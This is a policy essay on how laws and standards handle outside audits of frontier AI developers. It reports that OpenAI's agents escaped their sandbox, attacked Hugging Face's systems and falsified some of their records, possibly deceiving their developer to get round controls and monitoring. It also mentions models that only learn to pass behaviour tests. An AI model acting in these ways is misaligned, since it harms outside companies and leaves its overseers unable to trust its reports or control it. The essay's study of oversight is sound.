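The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act itself doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

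The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

- **A similar model is already known to be safe enough.** The developer can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through a full assessment.
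- **The developer can't find an evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the initial judgment that its new model is no more dangerous, which is one of the things an outside evaluator would want to check. The developer must explain its decision to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model, unlike an employer who claims an exemption from New York City's audit law. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

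Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and prove its compliance to the Commission in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

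No American evaluator of a frontier developer has comparable powers. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the company's safeguards. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the Commission could insist on examining a developer's safeguards if they were relevant to the developer's duties under the act.

### What California and New York ask developers to say

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call its approach "trust but verify" in a report of the same name from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies are supposed to verify the developers' claims.

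California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains two requirements about outside assessment. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

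A developer can meet the second requirement by truthfully writing that no outsider was involved. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips one model, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promised only to consult outsiders "where appropriate" would risk very little, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

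Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute supports this objection. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the claim and said that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its framework. California officials would not say whether they were investigating. The group could compare two of OpenAI's published documents, which might not have been possible without such disclosures, but it could not force anyone to resolve the dispute.

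New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires disclosure but not an independent audit. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### The audits that lawmakers dropped

Both states considered requiring audits. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

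New York lawmakers removed a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its audit requirement in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describe each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation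 and $3 million for each later one.

DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials. But the audit mostly checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The audit of pymetrics had the same limitation.

The developer also hires the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading auditors' independence on a scale. For control of the auditor, the top grade requires that someone other than the audited party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. Audits in Illinois and under Europe's Digital Services Act would fall short of that grade, even though they come with strong access rights.

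StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The laws may help developers find a recognised auditor, but SB 53 still doesn't require them to hire one.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

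When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, many people expected the new state laws to require a report. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
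2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury

The attack on Hugging Face physically injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so only the fourth kind could apply. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

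Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task. METR strengthened the case for deception in August, when it reported that agents had falsified some of their records.

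The exception for tests probably didn't excuse OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and nothing suggests that it wanted them to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception too broadly when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

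The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with limited financial harm was too far removed from this. One could argue that an attack on a company by hundreds of agents acting without orders shows that a much worse attack has become more likely. But many improvements in a model's abilities make worse attacks possible, and the law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material".

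State officials agreed that OpenAI did not have to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The hearing took place 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records, but the condition about catastrophic risk might have led officials to the same conclusion even with that evidence.

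Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition requires a report only if a developer has already established both that a model deceived it and how much the risk has grown. The developer may not know either until someone investigates. Legislators had also narrowed some kinds of incident in September 2025 to those that cause harm. Without that change, the law might well have covered a loss of control that hurt nobody.

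Even a mandatory report under SB 53 would have told the public almost nothing. It needs to contain only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report goes to the state and is exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the public will get a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. OpenAI's voluntary statement and METR's investigation revealed far more than the law would have required.

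The incident has led some to change their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the attack, so a company can face official questions even when it had no duty to report.

### Proposals after the attack

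Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of federal legislation that would require audits of frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and four triggers, three of which don't require harm. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

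DLA Piper reports that an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. The threat of losing a licence might discourage lenient audits, but a similar threat in Gujarat's old rules did little good while hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

A stronger proposal came from California in December 2026. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) describes a bill under which the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, so developers would no longer choose who examines them. They would have to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face within 24 hours, and the state could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

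Federal law could preempt such state rules, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where that happens. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national disclosure requirement, Illinois's audit requirement might end before any audit took place.

### What each design lets the public enforce

These laws use three main designs: a required audit, a required statement about audits, and inspection by a regulator.

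| Design | Main examples | What the law can hold a company to | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required audit | Digital Services Act; Illinois from 2028 | Having the audit and publishing it; in the EU, also responding to it | An outsider's conclusions, with redactions |
| Required statement | SB 53; RAISE Act | Publishing the statement and not misleading people; in California, also following its own framework | The company's own account |
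| Direct inspection | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | The legal duty itself, such as reducing a serious risk | Whatever the regulator publishes |

Members of the public can enforce very little of this themselves. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue over a missing or false document, though California also lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. In Europe, users can complain to a national regulator about a platform and seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Digital Services Act. The AI Act lets businesses that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its developer, but gives ordinary users no equivalent right.

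The public instead gets evidence it can use to press officials to act, and an audit provides the best evidence of this kind. If an auditor in Illinois reports that a developer skipped a promised test, the attorney general gets the finding without having to look for it, and journalists can ask why if no action follows. In California, the same omission might stay hidden unless an employee reported it or the company's own documents revealed it.

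A regulator with inspection powers could also find the omission and could do more about it, but it has to decide to look, and it may keep its findings confidential. The size of the penalty affects how seriously a company takes the threat of enforcement. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

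## Proposed standards for auditors of frontier developers

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but there is no agreed standard for how thorough these audits must be or who is qualified to do them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance).

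The level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Customers might easily mistake "AAL-2" for a safety score, so a company that advertises the level should have to state the auditor's conclusion beside it.

### The four levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor might conclude | Rough cost |
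|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system and its written reasoning; a few internal documents | "We found no evidence of this danger in our tests" | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also output probabilities, samples of logs, records of computing use, safety cases and staff in several departments | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules in this case | $1 million or more |
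| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision in the company | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, with inspections at short notice | The same, even if the company tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

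An AAL-1 audit covers a single system. The auditor tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and interviews a few key staff, but mostly relies on the company's statements for everything else. This can expose an obvious danger, or a policy that the company's documents contradict, but it can't show whether staff follow the policy.

At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, compares records of release decisions with the official rules, and confirms that customers get the model that was audited. These checks can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is deliberately hiding anything.

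AAL-3 covers the whole company. Several accredited auditors follow its work for years, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports. The auditors account for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run should leave a gap in the records. AAL-4 is for cases where AAL-3 isn't enough, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

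Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers might include any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't say which developers should meet the two higher levels, which are not yet feasible, but they want the leading companies to start trying them.

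The attack on Hugging Face shows why the higher levels cover more than public models. The main model involved was an internal prototype, so an auditor who had tested only public models could have truthfully reported that those models were well controlled. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the company makes a change that undermines them.

The cost estimates are very uncertain and may be too low for AI agents. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, which would take up most of the budget for an AAL-1 audit even without counting staff pay.

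### Where METR's and OpenAI's arrangements fall

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-1 is the lowest grade, so favouritism isn't much of a concern. The grade fits because METR read a confidential report and questioned staff but relied on Anthropic to confirm many of its assumptions.

The scale predates the later arrangements, so placing them on it takes judgment. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed used the kind of evidence expected at AAL-2, but it addressed only one question, and METR did not test the unreleased models. It seems best to call the study AAL-2 work on a narrow subject rather than an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic. The METR team that now has employee-like access could carry out a full AAL-2 audit. That audit would still fall short of AAL-3, which requires the authority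 to examine anything and an oversight body that checks the auditors.

METR's investigation at OpenAI was closer to AAL-1, because it was short and the investigators could see only what OpenAI gave them. But METR's check for missing transcripts belongs higher on the scale, because Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards for the highest levels.

Of OpenAI's four embedded assessments, Apollo's is closest to AAL-2 because of its length and its access to training data and monitoring systems. But it covers only one kind of risk, and OpenAI limits which staff Apollo can talk to. Transluce will do some AAL-2 work by checking OpenAI's own tests, but in much less time. Goodfire's access to the models' internals is typical of AAL-3, but its work differs too much from an audit to be placed on the scale. METR's assessment of a large training run is hard to place until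 more is known about its length and terms.

At the first two levels, none of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception by the company, even if the auditor did everything right.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Many companies already have their AI work certified by an outside body, usually under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. For example, the organisation must assess risks, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body checks whether the organisation meets the requirements and, if so, issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with a smaller check each year.

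ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, requires the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 to be competent and impartial. This gives customers a reason to trust the certificate, but the certificate covers only the company's management system.

Suppose a company's rules require staff to test every new medical chatbot, record its error rate and get a manager's approval before release. The test finds dangerous advice in 8 percent of answers, and the manager approves the chatbot anyway. A certification auditor would find that the company had completed each required step. The auditor might question how the manager weighed the risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate.

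Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. It later went eleven months without noticing the gap in its filter for chemical and biological weapons. The certification body did not necessarily make a mistake, because a company with a sound process for finding faults can still find one late. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filter worked would have been wrong.

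The certificate can still make an audit easier, since an auditor has little to check if a company keeps no record of its tests or decisions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) groups ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use internally, and argues that outside assurance can provide stronger grounds for trust.

### Grading independence and evidence

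The assurance levels depend heavily on access, but an auditor with excellent access may still be relying on altered records. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol for audits of AI agents that gives three separate grades from 0 to 3:

- **Control of the auditor.** A company that reviews itself gets 0. An outside auditor whom the company pays gets 2.
- **Shared technology.** An AI auditor built on the same model as the audited system gets 0, because the two are likely to have the same blind spots.
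- **Evidence.** An agent's own account of its actions gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Higher grades require records that would reveal tampering.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since an independent auditor can still be fooled by forged logs.

Their case for grading shared technology rests on some simple mathematics. Suppose an AI agent and an AI auditor each miss a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a fault is

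p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If the developer and the auditor each miss 20 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of faults escape both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12 percent do. With a correlation of 1, 20 percent do, and the auditor finds no faults that the developer missed.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between auditors, n auditors are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite earlier research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes.

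METR's investigation at OpenAI would do badly under this protocol. OpenAI controlled the logs, so the evidence would get 1 at most. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that included that model's own actions, and that analysis would probably get 0 wherever no person repeated it. The overall grade could then be 0, the same as for a company that reviews itself. This seems too harsh for an investigation that revealed so much, and readers would learn more from the three separate grades than from the lowest one.

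Even genuine records can mislead if they are incomplete. A tamper-proof log would still show no incidents for any period when a monitor was switched off. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation was completed, what it covered and what it excluded.

The protocol has not been tested in the field. In the paper's mathematical model, a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on assumed values, such as a 0.6 probability that an internal team reports a fault. The paper also stresses that a high grade does not certify a system as safe, because an independent auditor with reliable evidence can still ask the wrong question.

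### A trial on two ordinary systems

Kim and colleagues tried out their method on two real systems. One labels business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers also interviewed six experts. Their method consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric for rating the system and how it was built, and a report template.

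They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials themselves, so we don't know whether other auditors would find the same problems. The trials also couldn't show how many problems the method missed. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in a system and give it to several teams of auditors, much as researchers did with the model that had a hidden objective.

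Neither tool was a frontier model. A housing agency can say fairly clearly what its software is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it.

### Whether standards must come first

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to do well on such tests.

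A claim that "our models are closely monitored" gives an auditor very little to check. An auditor could test a claim that a monitor catches 95 percent of a specified set of sabotage attempts, but would still need to know whether those attempts resemble what a model would do. More access doesn't solve this problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that key companies have promised evaluators access.

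Even familiar tests lack fixed rules. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that OpenAI scored one model on a mathematics test using the most common of 64 answers, and a later model using the most common of 8. An auditor could confirm both scores and still not know how much the later model had improved on the earlier one. Agents are even harder to test. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods are poorly suited to them.

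Audits can help create the missing standards. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate important questions without waiting for them, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that rival companies can copy methods that work and outside scientists can check the evaluators' reasoning. METR's reviews have already suggested some useful rules. For example, a company that surveys its staff should not count a missing answer as a "no", and an auditor who receives a set of transcripts should check it against a second record.

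METR's work also shows that some company claims are specific enough to check, such as Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But METR's own estimate of Anthropic's progress has a wide range, which supports Cotra's view as well.

The objection therefore seems stronger against certificates than against investigations. An auditor can't responsibly certify that a model is safe from loss of control when nobody agrees on how to measure that risk, but can report what the evidence shows and what remains unknown. Such reports help to build standards only if other people can see the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The rest of the field may learn almost nothing from a private audit, even if the audited company improves.

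Governments are working on shared methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly made up of AI safety institutes, has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Brundage and colleagues warn that conventional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change.

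### The shortage of auditors

By a rough calculation, demand for audits could quickly exceed supply. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence. If ten developers each had one assessment the size of Apollo's per category every year, the work would occupy 80 people full time. METR has about 35 employees, and not all of them are evaluators.

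Few people know enough about AI, security and auditing to lead this work, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting auditors by speciality, and combining small expert groups with large professional firms. They also worry that auditors could be sued for far more than their fees, and so might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would protect auditors who act in good faith, while ensuring that someone remains liable for harm.

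Stricter independence rules make audits more credible but worsen the shortage of auditors. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. The forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at a company while judging its models.

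A version of AB 1405, California's new law on AI auditors, prohibits registered auditors from seeking or negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters. This rule excludes very few experts because it doesn't disqualify people for jobs they previously held. It also doesn't stop an auditor from being lenient with a company in the hope of a later job offer. Preventing that would require a waiting period before the auditor could work for the company.

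The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate, but the body would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Legal protection for certified companies

Companies may avoid voluntary audits because a bad result can be used against them in court. One way to overcome this is to give legal protection to companies that agree to be audited. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains.

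The presumption was rebuttable, so an injured person could still have won by proving carelessness. Claimants in negligence cases already have to do this, but they would also have had to overcome the certificate, usually without access to the company's records. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and a claimant in his position would have had even less chance against a certified developer.

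The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection. The version Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 has no presumption of reasonable care. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law is voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for the "independent verification organizations" it will designate. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

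Other governments are considering the same model. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether the state should have such organisations and license them. Fathom says in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the proposed federal Great American AI Act builds on its idea. Any of these efforts could bring back the stronger legal protection that California dropped.

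There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. Protection could persuade companies to accept audits that the law doesn't require, and a developer that has taken every sensible precaution arguably should not be liable for everything a criminal does with its model. Brundage and colleagues think the case is strongest for deliberate misuse that even the best safeguards could not have prevented, but they warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

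### When a certificate works like a disclaimer

Critics say disclaimers protect companies without making products safer. An audit certificate could do the same, probably more effectively, because a judge or jury may trust an independent auditor more than a company's own warning. It could also affect people who never used the product. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers and the patients sued the developer, it could cite the certificate in its defense, even though the patients had never seen it or agreed to anything.

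Several terms would make this less likely:

- The protection covers only the risks and the version of the system that the auditor examined. An audit of hacking risks would not help a developer whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself.
- It ends when the company makes a significant change to the system, or learns of a serious fault and doesn't fix it.
- The audit has to reach a minimum level, and the company has to pass. AAL-1 should not be enough, because the auditor largely takes the company's word.
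- The company loses the protection if it withheld important information from the auditor.
- Injured people can get the full report and the evidence behind it, under a court's confidentiality order if necessary.
- Someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

A company might decide that protection on these terms wasn't worth the trouble. Lawmakers would then have to choose between weakening the terms and requiring audits, as Illinois has done. Requiring audits seems better, since a company that has to be audited doesn't need a reward for agreeing.

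California's final wording avoids the worst of these problems but leaves one open. The law makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention the result. A developer could tell a jury that it had an approved audit even if the auditor found serious faults. The injured person's lawyer would presumably ask for the findings, and a court that saw them might treat the audit as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. If the court saw only the certificate, the developer would get credit for the audit, much as OpenAI got credit in *Walters* for its warnings, without anyone showing that the audit had made the product safer.
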